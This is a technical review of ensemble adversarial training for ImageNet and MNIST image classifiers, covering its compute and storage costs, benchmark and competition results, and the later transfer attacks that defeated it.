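In v3-adv's training, every batch takes one pass for the parameter update and half a pass to attack half of the images, or 1.5 passes. With n sources, including the model in training, and stored attacks for the static ones, only one batch in n needs a fresh attack. The average cost of a batch is then:

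$$c(n)=1+\frac{0.5}{n}$$

This gives 1.17 passes for three sources and 1.125 for four, which saves 22% and 25% of the compute per batch, respectively. The saving cannot exceed a third, because the update takes a full pass. The estimate assumes that a pass takes the same compute on every network, that reading stored attacks takes none, and that the static models already exist.

Tramèr and colleagues report that v3-adv trained for 187 epochs and that their two ensemble-trained Inception v3 models trained for 280. Multiplying epochs by passes per batch gives the total pass-epochs, where one pass-epoch is one pass over the whole training set.

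| Model | Epochs | Passes per batch with stored attacks | Total with stored attacks | Total with fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v3-adv | 187 | – | – | 281 |
| v3-adv-ens3 | 280 | 1.17 | 327 | 420 |
| v3-adv-ens4 | 280 | 1.125 | 315 | 420 |

With stored attacks, the ensemble-trained models would have needed 12% to 16% more computation than v3-adv. Making the stored attacks adds one more pass-epoch for each static model, which hardly matters. Tramèr and colleagues computed all the attacks during training, so the last column is closer to the computation they actually used, about 50% more than v3-adv. If a developer also had to train the static models, each static model would add the computation of a full ordinary training run.

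Adding more static models would not have changed this result. Even if the attacks took no compute, 280 epochs of parameter updates would take 280 pass-epochs, as much as all of v3-adv's training, including its attacks. To use no more compute than v3-adv, v3-adv-ens3 would have had to converge in about 240 epochs and v3-adv-ens4 in about 249. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on clean images alone for the first 10,000 of their 150,000 updates, which lowers v3-adv's total to about 274 pass-epochs and makes the comparison slightly worse for the ensemble method.

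A developer who only wanted to save computation could attack just 4 images in each batch of 32. This takes 1.125 passes, the same as the four-source ensemble with stored attacks, and needs no other models or storage. Kurakin and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy under Step-LL at ε = 16 by about 10 points. It also would not stop the model from weakening its own attacks.

### Why training took longer

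Tramèr and colleagues attribute the slower convergence to smaller batches and to the attacked images being harder to learn from. The batches were smaller because the attacks were not precomputed. To attack a static model during training, each machine must hold that model in memory alongside the one it is training. For v3-adv-ens4 this meant four networks at once, so they cut the batch on each of their 50 machines from 32 images to 16. Each update then used 800 images instead of 1,600, and training took 450,000 updates instead of 150,000.

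Stored attacks would have freed this memory, so the batches could have stayed at 32 images and training might have needed fewer than 280 epochs. *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, which later trained the same architecture with 1,600 images per update, reports that large batches helped it scale up. But Tramèr and colleagues did not test stored attacks with full batches, so we don't know how much of the delay came from the batch size rather than the harder images. If it was mostly the batch size, precomputing would have saved computation after all.

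Training slowed down much less for Inception ResNet v2. IRv2-adv-ens trained for 175 epochs, and Tramèr and colleagues say that "a baseline model" converges at around 160. They don't specify whether that baseline trained on its own one-step attacks or was an ordinary model. If it trained on its own attacks, it took about 240 pass-epochs, and IRv2-adv-ens with stored attacks would have taken about 204, a saving of 15%. If it was an ordinary model, it took about 160, and the comparison shows only that IRv2-adv-ens needed more computation than a model with no defence.

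Precomputing could save far more compute with multi-step attacks. Generating a fresh 10-step attack on half of each batch brings the total to 6 passes per batch, or 1,122 pass-epochs over 187 epochs. Using only stored 10-step attacks from two static models would take 207 pass-epochs, 187 for the updates and 20 for the attacks. In 2017, however, multi-step attacks transferred less well between models than single-step ones, so stored copies were less likely to challenge the model in training. Kurakin and colleagues took images that fooled one Inception v3 and tested them on another, trained from a different random start. At ε = 16, 56% of the FGSM images also fooled the second network, compared with 46% for the multi-step version of FGSM and 13% for the multi-step version of Step-LL.

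### How much storage the attacks need

Step-LL moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so the developer needs to store only the direction, which takes one bit per value. An Inception v3 input has 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values, so each stored attack takes about 34 kB. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images, so the attacks take about 43 GB for one static source and 129 GB for the three static sources of v3-adv-ens4.

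The same bits work for any perturbation size ε, so a training program can still draw a random ε for each image and multiply the stored directions by it. Storing the attacked images at 8 bits per value would take eight times the space, about 340 GB per source, and would permanently fix ε.

Multi-step attacks take more storage because they change many pixel values by less than the full budget. At ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, a value can change by any whole number from −16 to 16. Storing one of these 33 possibilities takes about five bits, so the attacks from one source model would take a little over 200 GB. A laboratory that trains on 50 machines could store any of these amounts.

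### Random crops

A stored attack fits only the exact image it was made for. Image classifiers usually train on altered copies of each photograph, which teaches them not to depend on an object's exact position. On ImageNet, the training program typically crops a random part of the picture, rescales it to the input size and sometimes mirrors it. The next epoch uses a different crop of the same photograph, so a perturbation made for the earlier crop no longer lines up.

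The developer could store perturbations for ten crops of each image, but this would take about 860 GB for two static source models, and training would be limited to those ten crops. Attacking a new crop in every epoch takes as much computation as not precomputing.

*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* measured how much the misalignment affects accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its method, ATTA, stores each image's perturbation at the end of an epoch and improves it with one more gradient step in the next. The usual alterations for CIFAR-10 are a mirror flip and a shift of up to four pixels. The table gives accuracy for three versions of ATTA.

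| Treatment of the stored perturbation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Images altered, perturbation reused without adjustment | 91.65% | 42.55% |
| Images not altered at all | 82.53% | 41.64% |
| Images altered, perturbation realigned each time | 85.71% | 50.96% |

To realign a perturbation, the program undoes the flip and shift after each attack, stores the result on a slightly enlarged copy of the image, and applies the new flip and shift in the next epoch. This recovered more than 8 points of robust accuracy. Realignment works well for CIFAR-10 because flips and small shifts move whole pixels, so the program can reverse them exactly. ImageNet crops also involve rescaling, which blends neighbouring pixels. Blending a pixel that should rise by ε with one that should fall by ε leaves a change near zero. A perturbation stored for the whole photograph would therefore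 probably lose strength when the program crops and rescales it.

ATTA takes its attacks from earlier versions of the model being trained, so it lacks the protection that Tramèr and colleagues wanted from fixed source models. It did save a lot of computation. Adding one gradient step per epoch for ten epochs produced attacks about as strong as a fresh 12-step attack, and training took 134 minutes, compared with 2,027 for the 10-step method, with slightly higher accuracy under PGD. However, the model changes so quickly early in training that attacks from those epochs soon become useless, and on CIFAR-10 ATTA discards all stored perturbations every ten epochs.

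A developer can also avoid the alignment problem by not randomly altering the training images. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) did this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and calls the method offline adversarial training. It computed attacks once, on an ordinary trained network of matching architecture, and added them permanently to the training set. For CIFAR-10 these were 40-step PGD attacks, and recomputing them would take 40 passes per image in every epoch. The models trained on them were Bayesian networks, which draw some of their weights at random each time they run.

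On MNIST, training on the stored attacks raised accuracy under transferred attacks from 56.4% to 93.6%, but accuracy under white-box PGD rose only from 0.9% to 2.1%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, it raised accuracy under transferred attacks from 24.5% to 84.3% and under white-box PGD from 5.6% to 57.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 85.8%.

The white-box result for CIFAR-10 is suspicious because accuracy under PGD fell only from 58.2% to 57.3% when the attack budget rose more than fourfold, from 0.015 to 0.07. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign of gradient masking. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* argues that its CIFAR-10 models do not mask their gradients, because white-box attacks did more damage than transferred ones. That rules out one symptom of masking, but it doesn't explain why the larger budget made almost no difference.

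## How well did these models resist transferred attacks when they were published?

Ensemble adversarial training did well against transferred attacks in a 2017 test by Tramèr and colleagues. Their best ImageNet model, IRv2-adv-ens, misclassified 20.2% of clean images and at most 27.0% of attacked ones, while the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 misclassified up to 44.4% of the attacked images. In August 2017, IRv2-adv-ens won the first round of a public competition. Two months later, after attackers had improved their methods and could download the model, it ranked 56th of 107.

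### The ImageNet test

Tramèr and colleagues picked 10,000 test images at random and allowed a perturbation budget of 16/256. They ran three one-step attacks (FGSM, Step-LL and R+Step-LL) and two multi-step attacks (I-FGSM and PGD). Their PGD used a loss that compares the score of the true class with the highest score among the other classes. They computed each attack on each of the three holdout models and on all three combined, which gave 20 attacked versions of the images. For each target model, they reported results on the version that caused the most errors.

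The strongest single attack is a reasonable measure because a transfer attacker can't see which attack worked. An attacker who could pick the best of the 20 attacks for each image would cause more errors than the strongest single attack does.

The table gives error rates. The last column is the worst transferred rate minus the clean rate. It is approximate because the clean rates come from the full test set and the other rates come from the 10,000 images.

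| Model | Clean images | Own Step-LL (white-box) | Worst transferred attack | Points added by that attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 29.2 |
| v3-adv | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% | 18.8 |
| v3-adv-ens3 | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 10.4 |
| v3-adv-ens4 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% | 9.2 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% | 24.8 |
| IRv2-adv | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% | 14.7 |
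| IRv2-adv-ens | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% | 6.8 |

Training a model on its own one-step attacks removed more than a third of the damage from transferred attacks. Adding attacks from fixed models removed about half of what remained, but raised clean error by 1.6 percentage points for v3-adv-ens3, 2.2 for v3-adv-ens4, and only 0.4 for IRv2-adv-ens.

The pattern is the same for top-5 error, which counts an image as wrong only if the true label is missing from the model's five best guesses. The worst transferred attack gave a top-5 error of 17.8% on the ordinary Inception ResNet v2, 11.7% on IRv2-adv and 7.9% on IRv2-adv-ens.

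FGSM, the oldest and simplest attack tested, transferred best. The multi-step attacks and R+Step-LL reduced accuracy less, and attacking the three holdout models together worked no better than attacking them one at a time. So the test included no attack that was both strong and good at transferring. Later researchers built such attacks, and by April 2020 the best had cut the accuracy of IRv2-adv-ens from 73% to 22%.

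Tramèr and colleagues later softened their claims. The 2018 conference version claims "strong" robustness to black-box attacks and a significant gain against "all" attacks from the holdout models. The 2020 revision changes "strong" to "stronger" and limits the claimed gain to the attacks they transferred.

They also tried smaller budgets and other source models, with similar results, and found that images computed on v3-adv-ens4 did not fool v3-adv-ens3 to any worrying extent. That last check matters because their transfer attacker knows the training procedure and the architectures of the static models, though not the trained parameters. Such an attacker could run ensemble adversarial training and use the resulting model as a source. However, the 20 attacks in the main test all come from ordinary models, and the paper gives no figures for the one check with an ensemble-trained source.

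### Two static sources or three

v3-adv-ens4 has the same architecture as v3-adv-ens3 but a third static source, Inception ResNet v2, so comparing the two shows how much extra variety in the attacks was worth.

Adding a third static source lowered the worst transferred error only from 34.0% to 33.4%, a difference that could easily be chance with 10,000 images. Going from no static sources to two had lowered it by 6.8 points. With the third source, clean error also rose by 0.6 points, and error under the model's own Step-LL attack rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that variety gives a marginal improvement and that the main benefit comes from decoupling, which means taking attacks from models that training cannot change.

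The ImageNet results are consistent with this conclusion but don't prove it. No ImageNet model was trained with exactly one static source, so going from none to two added both fixed attacks and variety among their sources. The third source was also similar to Inception v3, which was already in the group, and a less similar network might have helped more.

### Results on MNIST

The MNIST experiments do include models with a single static source. Tramèr and colleagues used the same four small networks as before, A to D. They trained one version of each with a static source of the same architecture, and another with three static sources of different architectures. Every version also trained on its own FGSM attacks.

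For the test, they retrained all four ordinary networks from new random starts and ran FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD on each, for a total of 12 attacks. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. (One caption in the paper gives ε = 16, which must be a mistake on that scale.) The table shows the error rate under the worst transferred attack, with the average over all 12 in brackets.

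| Network | Own attacks only | One static source | Three static sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8% (7.7%) | 6.6% (5.2%) | 6.5% (4.3%) |
| B, with input dropout | 8.9% (5.5%) | 6.8% (5.3%) | 8.8% (5.1%) |
| C | 29.3% (18.7%) | 17.2% (10.7%) | 14.5% (8.4%) |
| D | 32.5% (23.5%) | 38.6% (28.0%) | 29.8% (15.6%) |

On A and C, adding one static source of the same architecture gave most of the improvement. Such a source adds little variety, so this result supports the view that decoupling matters more than variety.

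Ensemble adversarial training made little difference on model B, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. Input dropout had already kept B from weakening its own attacks, so attacks from fixed models had less to correct.

The paper doesn't comment on a worse result for D. Compared with training D on its own attacks alone, using one static source raised its worst-case error by 6 points and its average error by 4.5 points. Using three sources lowered the average error by about a third, but lowered the worst-case error by less than 3 points.

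These tests were also easier than the ones on ImageNet for the networks with three static sources, because 9 of the 12 attacks came from architectures the network had already trained against, with only the random start changed. Each set of three sources left out one of the four architectures. Tramèr and colleagues say robustness to attacks from the omitted architecture improved too, but they report only the worst and average figures.

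MNIST is a weak test of robustness. More than 80% of the pixels in an average digit are pure black or pure white, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so rounding every pixel to black or white undoes nearly all of a perturbation with a budget of 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues added this rounding to an ordinary network, without adversarial training, and its error under white-box I-FGSM was at most 11.4%. That is lower than the worst error of C or D under transferred attacks, even with three static sources.

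Tramèr and colleagues also cite an outside test by Xiao and co-authors (2018), who trained a separate network to produce perturbations. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, models trained with ensemble adversarial training resisted these attacks, often better than models trained on multi-step attacks.

### Less gradient masking

The loss measurements described earlier show less masking in all three ensemble-trained models. On v3-adv-ens4, Step-LL reaches almost as large a share of the available loss as on an ordinary Inception v3.

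On ImageNet, transferred attacks had less of an advantage over attacks computed on the model itself after ensemble adversarial training. The worst transferred attack caused 14.2 points more error than the model's own Step-LL on v3-adv, but 4.0 points more on v3-adv-ens3. On v3-adv-ens4, the model's own Step-LL caused 9.9 points more error than the worst transferred attack. For Inception ResNet v2, the transferred attack's advantage shrank from 13.1 points to 1.0. The comparison is rough, because the transferred attacks include FGSM and the white-box results include only Step-LL.

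Tramèr and colleagues attribute the 43.3% error of v3-adv-ens4 on attacks computed from the model itself to its training, in which only a quarter of the attacks came from that model. Some of the increase over v3-adv may also come from Step-LL working properly again. The damaging perturbations probably existed for v3-adv too, but Step-LL failed to find them.

Some gradient masking remained on MNIST. Network C, trained with one static source model, misclassified 1.9% of FGSM images computed from its own gradients, but 17.2% of images from the worst transferred attack.

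Tramèr and colleagues also ran their search for adversarial perturbations at right angles to each other on v3-adv-ens3. They build k candidates from the signs of the gradient g, so that every candidate changes each pixel value by exactly ε and is equally aligned with those signs. If the loss were linear, each candidate r would be expected to raise it by:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g^{\top} r\big]=\frac{\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

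Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. A single candidate (k = 1) is the FGSM perturbation. With 100 candidates, each raises the loss by a tenth as much, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that no set of 100 such perturbations can all align better with the gradient's signs. On v3-adv-ens3, few images had many candidates that fooled the model. This is better evidence of robustness than the same result would be on v3-adv, because the search depends on the gradient and v3-adv-ens3 masks its gradient less. It still masks it somewhat, so the search may have missed some directions.

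### The NIPS 2017 competition

Tramèr and colleagues chose the attacks in their own test, but other people chose them in the competition that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. As Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, teams submitted programs that either attacked images or classified them, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. Attackers could not query the defences. They could change each pixel value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the 0–255 scale, with the limit drawn at random for each batch of 100 images, and each program had 500 seconds per batch. Kurakin and Goodfellow had also worked on ensemble adversarial training, and the organisers entered IRv2-adv-ens as a baseline defence.

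A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks. After the competition, the organisers also computed its accuracy against the attack that hurt it most:

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big],\qquad \text{worst}(d)=\min_{a\in A}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big]$$

A is the set of attacks and N is the number of images. The square brackets equal 1 when the defence d gives the attacked image a(I_k) its true label y_k, and 0 otherwise.

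The average makes the defences look stronger than they are, because A includes weak attacks. Of the 156 attacks in the final round, 65 were targeted, meaning they tried to produce a particular wrong label, and the organisers found these much weaker than the others.

The images were also easy. IRv2-adv-ens classified 97.9% of the clean images correctly, compared with 79.8% on ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues describe the images as an "easy" subset of ImageNet's test set, but according to the competition report, the organisers collected new photographs, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand.

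In the first development round, on 1 August 2017, IRv2-adv-ens came first among 70 submissions with a score of 95.3%, ahead of the runner-up's 89.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then released the model to the public, and most of the top final submissions built on it. The final round evaluated 107 defences using a secret set of 5,000 images. The table gives the results for the relevant entries.

| Rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Worst accuracy |
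|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TsAIL: four classifiers, each with its own network in front that removes perturbations | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim: random resizing and padding, then IRv2-adv-ens | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 4 | erko: a smoothing filter, then several adversarially trained models | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes: random changes to the image, then IRv2-adv-ens | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | IRv2-adv-ens alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

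The average score of IRv2-adv-ens fell by 18 points in two months, and at least one attack beat it almost completely. The attacks had improved, and attackers could now compute gradients on the released model itself, but the results don't separate these two causes. The winning attack, also from TsAIL, was computed on eight models at once, including IRv2-adv-ens, v3-adv-ens3 and v3-adv-ens4, so it was partly a white-box attack against those three.

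Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, reported a cleaner test of transfer because he kept v3-adv-ens3 and v3-adv-ens4 out of his source models. His attack took several steps, applied small random distortions to the image, and used seven source models, including v3-adv and IRv2-adv-ens. At a budget of 16/255, it fooled the two held-out models on 62.8% and 58.1%, respectively, of the images that the ordinary Inception v3 had classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues had reported worst-case error rates of 34.0% and 33.4% for these models, counting images they got wrong even without an attack.

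Tramèr and colleagues say that defences using ensemble adversarial training had better worst-case scores. Their best example is the entry by Moraes, which kept 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack, including those aimed directly at the released model. They contrast it with the winning defence, which fell to 11.8%, but the winner also used ensemble-trained models. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), two of its four classifiers were models that Tramèr and colleagues had released. IRv2-adv-ens alone had a worst-case score of 1.9%, so the random changes that Moraes made to each image must account for much of his result, probably because they disrupted perturbations computed for the released model.

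The winning entry, from the TsAIL team, used precomputed attacks to train networks that remove adversarial perturbations. The team attacked 20,000 ImageNet training images in advance with 14 kinds of attack, mostly multi-step attacks on groups of models, and trained one such network per classifier. Like a classifier trained on attacks from static sources, these networks could not weaken the attacks they learned from. The entry had the best average score, but it remained vulnerable to at least one attack that differed enough from those in its training set.

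Kurakin and colleagues concluded in their competition report that practical systems might reach reasonable robustness against attackers without access to the model, but noted that worst-case results were much weaker than the averages. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) soon presented a stronger attack. It fooled rebuilt versions of the top three defences and three of the official baselines, including IRv2-adv-ens, 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the attack that had won the competition.

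## Why did stronger transfer attacks defeat these models?

Ensemble adversarial training trained models to resist one-step attacks computed on other networks, but left them vulnerable to multi-step attacks. This seemed tolerable in 2017 because multi-step attacks transferred poorly between models, and Tramèr and colleagues argued that an attacker without access to the model could use them only if they transferred reliably. Between 2018 and 2020, other researchers published multi-step attacks that transferred reliably. By 2026, the best such attacks fooled the ensemble-trained models on about nine images in ten.

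### What the theorem allows

The theorem behind the method could not rule this out. Its bound on the gap between the training loss and the loss under a future attacker 𝒜* includes the discrepancy, the one term that more training data does not shrink:

$$\mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal H}(\mathcal A_{train},\mathcal A^{*})=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\;\sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{\mathcal A_i}\big[h_1(x)=h_2(x)\big]-\Pr_{\mathcal A^{*}}\big[h_1(x)=h_2(x)\big]\Big|$$

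Here 𝒜ᵢ stands for the attacks from static model i, and ℋ is the set of classifiers the developer could have trained. The classifiers h₁ and h₂ are the pair in ℋ whose rate of agreement changes most.

The discrepancy and the error rate both lie between 0 and 1. When the discrepancy is close to 1, the bound is useless because it allows almost any error rate.

The discrepancy can easily be large. Suppose ℋ contains a classifier that can tell a static model's noise from the new attacker's noise. Let h₁ answer "dog" to every image, and let h₂ answer "dog" to images with the static model's noise and "cat" to the rest. The two agree on every training attack and disagree on every new one, so the discrepancy is 1. A network as large as Inception v3 can probably learn this distinction.

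Even without such a classifier, the bound guarantees little. Suppose ℋ contains a classifier that labels every attacked image correctly. Any other classifier's accuracy is then its rate of agreement with this one. If a new attack lowers the trained model's accuracy by 50 points, the discrepancy is at least 0.5, so the bound allows a drop at least that large.

The theorem doesn't require the future attacker to respect the perturbation budget, and a new kind of change can greatly reduce accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues rotated each MNIST digit by 20° before running a white-box I-FGSM attack. Accuracy fell to 65% for both the network that rounds pixels to black or white and the multi-step model of Mądry and colleagues, although the rotation alone caused less than 5% error. When they also flipped five random pixels, accuracy fell below 50%.

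The attackers who defeated the ImageNet models used the same kind of perturbation, within the same budget, but computed it differently.

### Four ways to make a multi-step attack transfer

A multi-step attack follows the source model's gradient from point to point, so the perturbation depends on details that other models don't share. Each technique below makes the perturbation depend less on the gradient at any single point.

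The multi-step attacks of 2017 used only the current gradient at each step. Dong and co-authors (2018) added momentum, a running total of past gradients:

$$g^{t+1}=\mu\,g^{t}+\frac{\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\|_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})\big)$$

The division gives every step's gradient the same total size, so no single step dominates. With μ = 0 the attack is ordinary I-FGSM. With μ = 1, the value that later papers use, all past gradients count equally. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel is 3, 2, −1 and 2 over four steps. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, up, down and up. With μ = 1 the running total is 3, 5, 4 and 6, so the momentum attack moves the pixel up every time.

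Xie and co-authors (2019) instead changed the image at each step of the attack, resizing it at random, padding its border, and computing the gradient through the altered copy. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions in the source model stops working when the positions move, so the attack favours perturbations that survive resizing. This attack fooled the competition's top defences and baselines 73.0% of the time on average.

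Dong and co-authors (2019) looked for perturbations that also work when the image shifts by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would take one pass per copy. But a convolutional network's gradient for a shifted image is roughly a shifted version of its original gradient, so blurring one gradient with a fixed kernel W gives nearly the same average:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(W*\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

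Blurring the gradient with a 7×7 kernel covers 49 shifts in one pass. It also removes the gradient's finest detail, which is probably the part most specific to one network.

Wu and co-authors (2020) changed the way the gradient flows back through the source model. In a residual network, each block adds a correction r(z) to its input z, and the skip connection carries z forward unchanged. The gradient through a block is therefore 1 + r′(z), where the 1 comes from the skip connection. Their attack multiplies the other part by a factor γ below 1:

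$$\prod_{l}\big(1+\gamma\, r_l'(z_l)\big)$$

For two blocks, this product is 1 + γr₁′ + γr₂′ + γ²r₁′r₂′. Parts of the gradient that pass through more corrections shrink more, so the skip connections contribute a larger share. The attack works only if the source model has skip connections, as the popular ResNet models do. Inception v3 has none.

### The April 2020 addendum

Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged these attacks in the April 2020 revision of their paper. The earlier abstract ended with the model's win in the first round of the competition, and the revised one adds that more elaborate transfer attacks could significantly reduce the models' accuracy. In a new subsection, they attribute the stronger attacks to momentum, altered images and skip-connection gradients, and report that the attack by Wu and co-authors cut the accuracy of IRv2-adv-ens from 73% to 22%.

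The budget had changed only from 16/256 to 16/255, and the attacker did not need to see the model. The addendum doesn't identify the images or source model behind the 22%, so the two figures may come from different images, but a 51-point difference is far too large to come only from the choice of images.

Tramèr and colleagues say in the addendum that ensemble adversarial training "still improves" robustness to the newer attacks. But they concede that multi-step adversarial training, which researchers had by then applied to ImageNet, supersedes their results. They call multi-step training the state of the art for resisting a fixed type of perturbation, whether or not the attacker can see the model.

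### Four source models or twenty

Attackers can also compute one perturbation on several models at once. Tramèr and colleagues tried this with their three holdout models in 2017 and found it no better than attacking one model at a time, but it helps a great deal with more source models and better attacks.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, collected 20 public convolutional classifiers, none of them adversarially trained. Their attacks took ten steps with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. They used 1,000 images that all the tested models classify correctly without an attack, so clean errors don't inflate the success rates.

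They compared three ways of using the models. The first uses the same four models at every step, the second draws four of the 20 at random at each step, and the third uses all 20 at every step, which takes five times the computation and memory. The table gives attack success rates on v3-adv-ens4 and IRv2-adv-ens, in that order.

| Technique | Same four models | Four drawn from 20 at each step | All 20 models |
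|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 78.3% / 69.1% | 93.6% / 89.6% | 97.2% / 95.2% |
| Random resizing | 91.7% / 88.2% | 95.2% / 93.0% | 98.1% / 97.6% |
| Averaging over shifts | 84.9% / 79.6% | 94.1% / 92.2% | 97.3% / 96.6% |

The second column takes no more computation per step than the first. Over ten steps, the random draws include about 18 of the 20 models on average, and momentum carries forward information from earlier steps.

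Yang and colleagues also measured how similar the source models' gradients are. For four models, the average cosine similarity between two models' gradients was only 0.0055, so the gradients were almost at right angles. A simple model shows why averaging them still helps. Suppose each gradient consists of a part that all models share and a part specific to one model, and that all gradients have the same length. If ρ is the similarity between any two of them, the average over m models has this similarity to the gradient of an unseen model:

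$$\frac{\rho\sqrt m}{\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}}$$

For ρ = 0.0055, the formula gives a similarity of 0.0055 for one source model, 0.011 for four and 0.023 for twenty. Averaging partly cancels the parts of the gradients that are specific to each model but keeps the shared part, so an attack built on twenty models is about four times as well aligned with the target's gradient as an attack built on one. These similarities are small, but their effects add up over the more than 100,000 pixel values in an ImageNet image. The formula is only approximate because the attack averages the models' output scores rather than their gradients.

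Which source models are used may matter even more than how many. In another table in the same paper, the momentum attack with four source models succeeds only 41.9% of the time on v3-adv-ens4 and 27.7% on IRv2-adv-ens. A different choice of four models could explain the gap between the two tables.

In the same tests, two vision transformers with no adversarial training resisted better than the ensemble-trained models v3-adv-ens4 and IRv2-adv-ens. With the same four source models and momentum, the attack fooled ViT-B on 54.7% of the images and Swin-B on 52.0%. Transformers, which split an image into patches and compare the patches with each other, are very different from the convolutional source models. This difference protected them more than ensemble adversarial training protected the other two models.

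### Attacks from a single model in 2026

An attacker with only one source model can get a similar effect by averaging over altered copies of the image:

$$\bar g^{\,t}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(f(T_j(x^{t})),\,y\big)$$

Each T_j is a random alteration, such as a stretch or a tilt. *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats each pairing of an alteration with the source model as a separate ensemble member. Its attack, FRO, stretches and shrinks parts of the image, then tilts the whole image in perspective. FRO uses 21 copies at each of ten steps, or 210 passes per image, which takes about 0.4 seconds on one graphics card. The Step-LL attacks in the models' training used one pass per image.

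FRO attacks computed on an ordinary Inception v3 fooled v3-adv-ens3 96.2% of the time, v3-adv-ens4 93.3% and IRv2-adv-ens 89.7%. The budget was ε = 16/255, the same as in the 2020 addendum.

Liu and colleagues describe their images only as a subset of ImageNet that follows the specification of TransferAttack, a public library of transfer attacks. These are probably the ImageNet-compatible images from the 2017 competition, which most papers in this field use. They don't define success, so their rates may include images that the target misclassifies without any attack. If they used the competition images, this would have little effect on the rate for IRv2-adv-ens, which was 97.9% accurate on the clean images in the competition's first round. The effect would be larger on randomly chosen ImageNet images, because the model misclassifies 20.2% of those without an attack.

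Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested the same three models with the same budget on 1,000 competition images. They count an attack as successful if the predicted label differs from the true one. Each model is a single classifier, although they describe the three as ensembles of three or four networks. Their attack, PIA, averages over 20 random perspective views of the image. A second version, PIA-Mix, draws about half of its copies from an earlier attack called SID.

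Both papers also tested SIA, which alters blocks of the image separately, and SID, which places the image at several sizes and positions. The last column shows results for a model that both papers label "AT", for adversarial training. Liu and colleagues credit its method to Mądry and colleagues, who train on multi-step attacks.

| Attack and source model | Ordinary Inception v3 | v3-adv-ens3 | v3-adv-ens4 | IRv2-adv-ens | AT |
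|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA, ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 46.0% | 42.3% | 23.2% | 41.0% |
| SID, ResNet-50 | 97.9% | 58.1% | 54.5% | 33.2% | 42.2% |
| PIA-Mix, ResNet-50 | 98.5% | 65.3% | 59.8% | 39.4% | 43.5% |
| PIA-Mix, DenseNet-121 | 98.3% | 66.9% | 61.1% | 40.6% | 43.1% |
| SIA, Inception v3 | source | 90.9% | 89.4% | 80.4% | 37.8% |
| SID, Inception v3 | source | 91.7% | 91.6% | 82.9% | 40.0% |
| FRO, Inception v3 | source | 96.2% | 93.3% | 89.7% | 43.0% |

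The first four rows come from Liang and colleagues and the last three from Liu and colleagues. SID fooled IRv2-adv-ens 33.2% of the time when the attacks were made on ResNet-50 and 82.9% when they were made on Inception v3. The two papers used slightly different settings, but the source model probably accounts for most of this difference.

Two of the targets use the Inception v3 architecture, and the third is closely related to it. All three had trained on Step-LL images from static source models that included Inception v3, yet multi-step images from the same architecture still fooled them. Liu and colleagues may not have used the same trained copy of Inception v3, but the weakness can't come simply from an unfamiliar kind of source model. The attack method had changed, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

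### Does the training still help?

The results from ResNet-50 support the claim that ensemble adversarial training still improves robustness. PIA-Mix fooled the ordinary Inception v3 on 98.5% of the images and v3-adv-ens3 on 65.3%, a gap of 33 points. But the advantage shrinks as attacks improve. The gap was 50 points under SIA, an older attack from 2023.

Ensemble adversarial training showed little benefit against FRO when Inception v3 was the source model. FRO fooled Inception v4, a normally trained model, 96.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as it fooled v3-adv-ens3. It fooled IRv2-adv-ens a little less often, 89.7% of the time. The comparison between Inception v4 and v3-adv-ens3 is imperfect because v3-adv-ens3 is closer in architecture to the source model, which makes it easier to attack.

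A defender can't count on an attacker choosing an unsuitable source model, particularly when the training recipe and the models are public. The rows with Inception v3 are therefore a better guide to the protection these models offer than the rows with ResNet-50.

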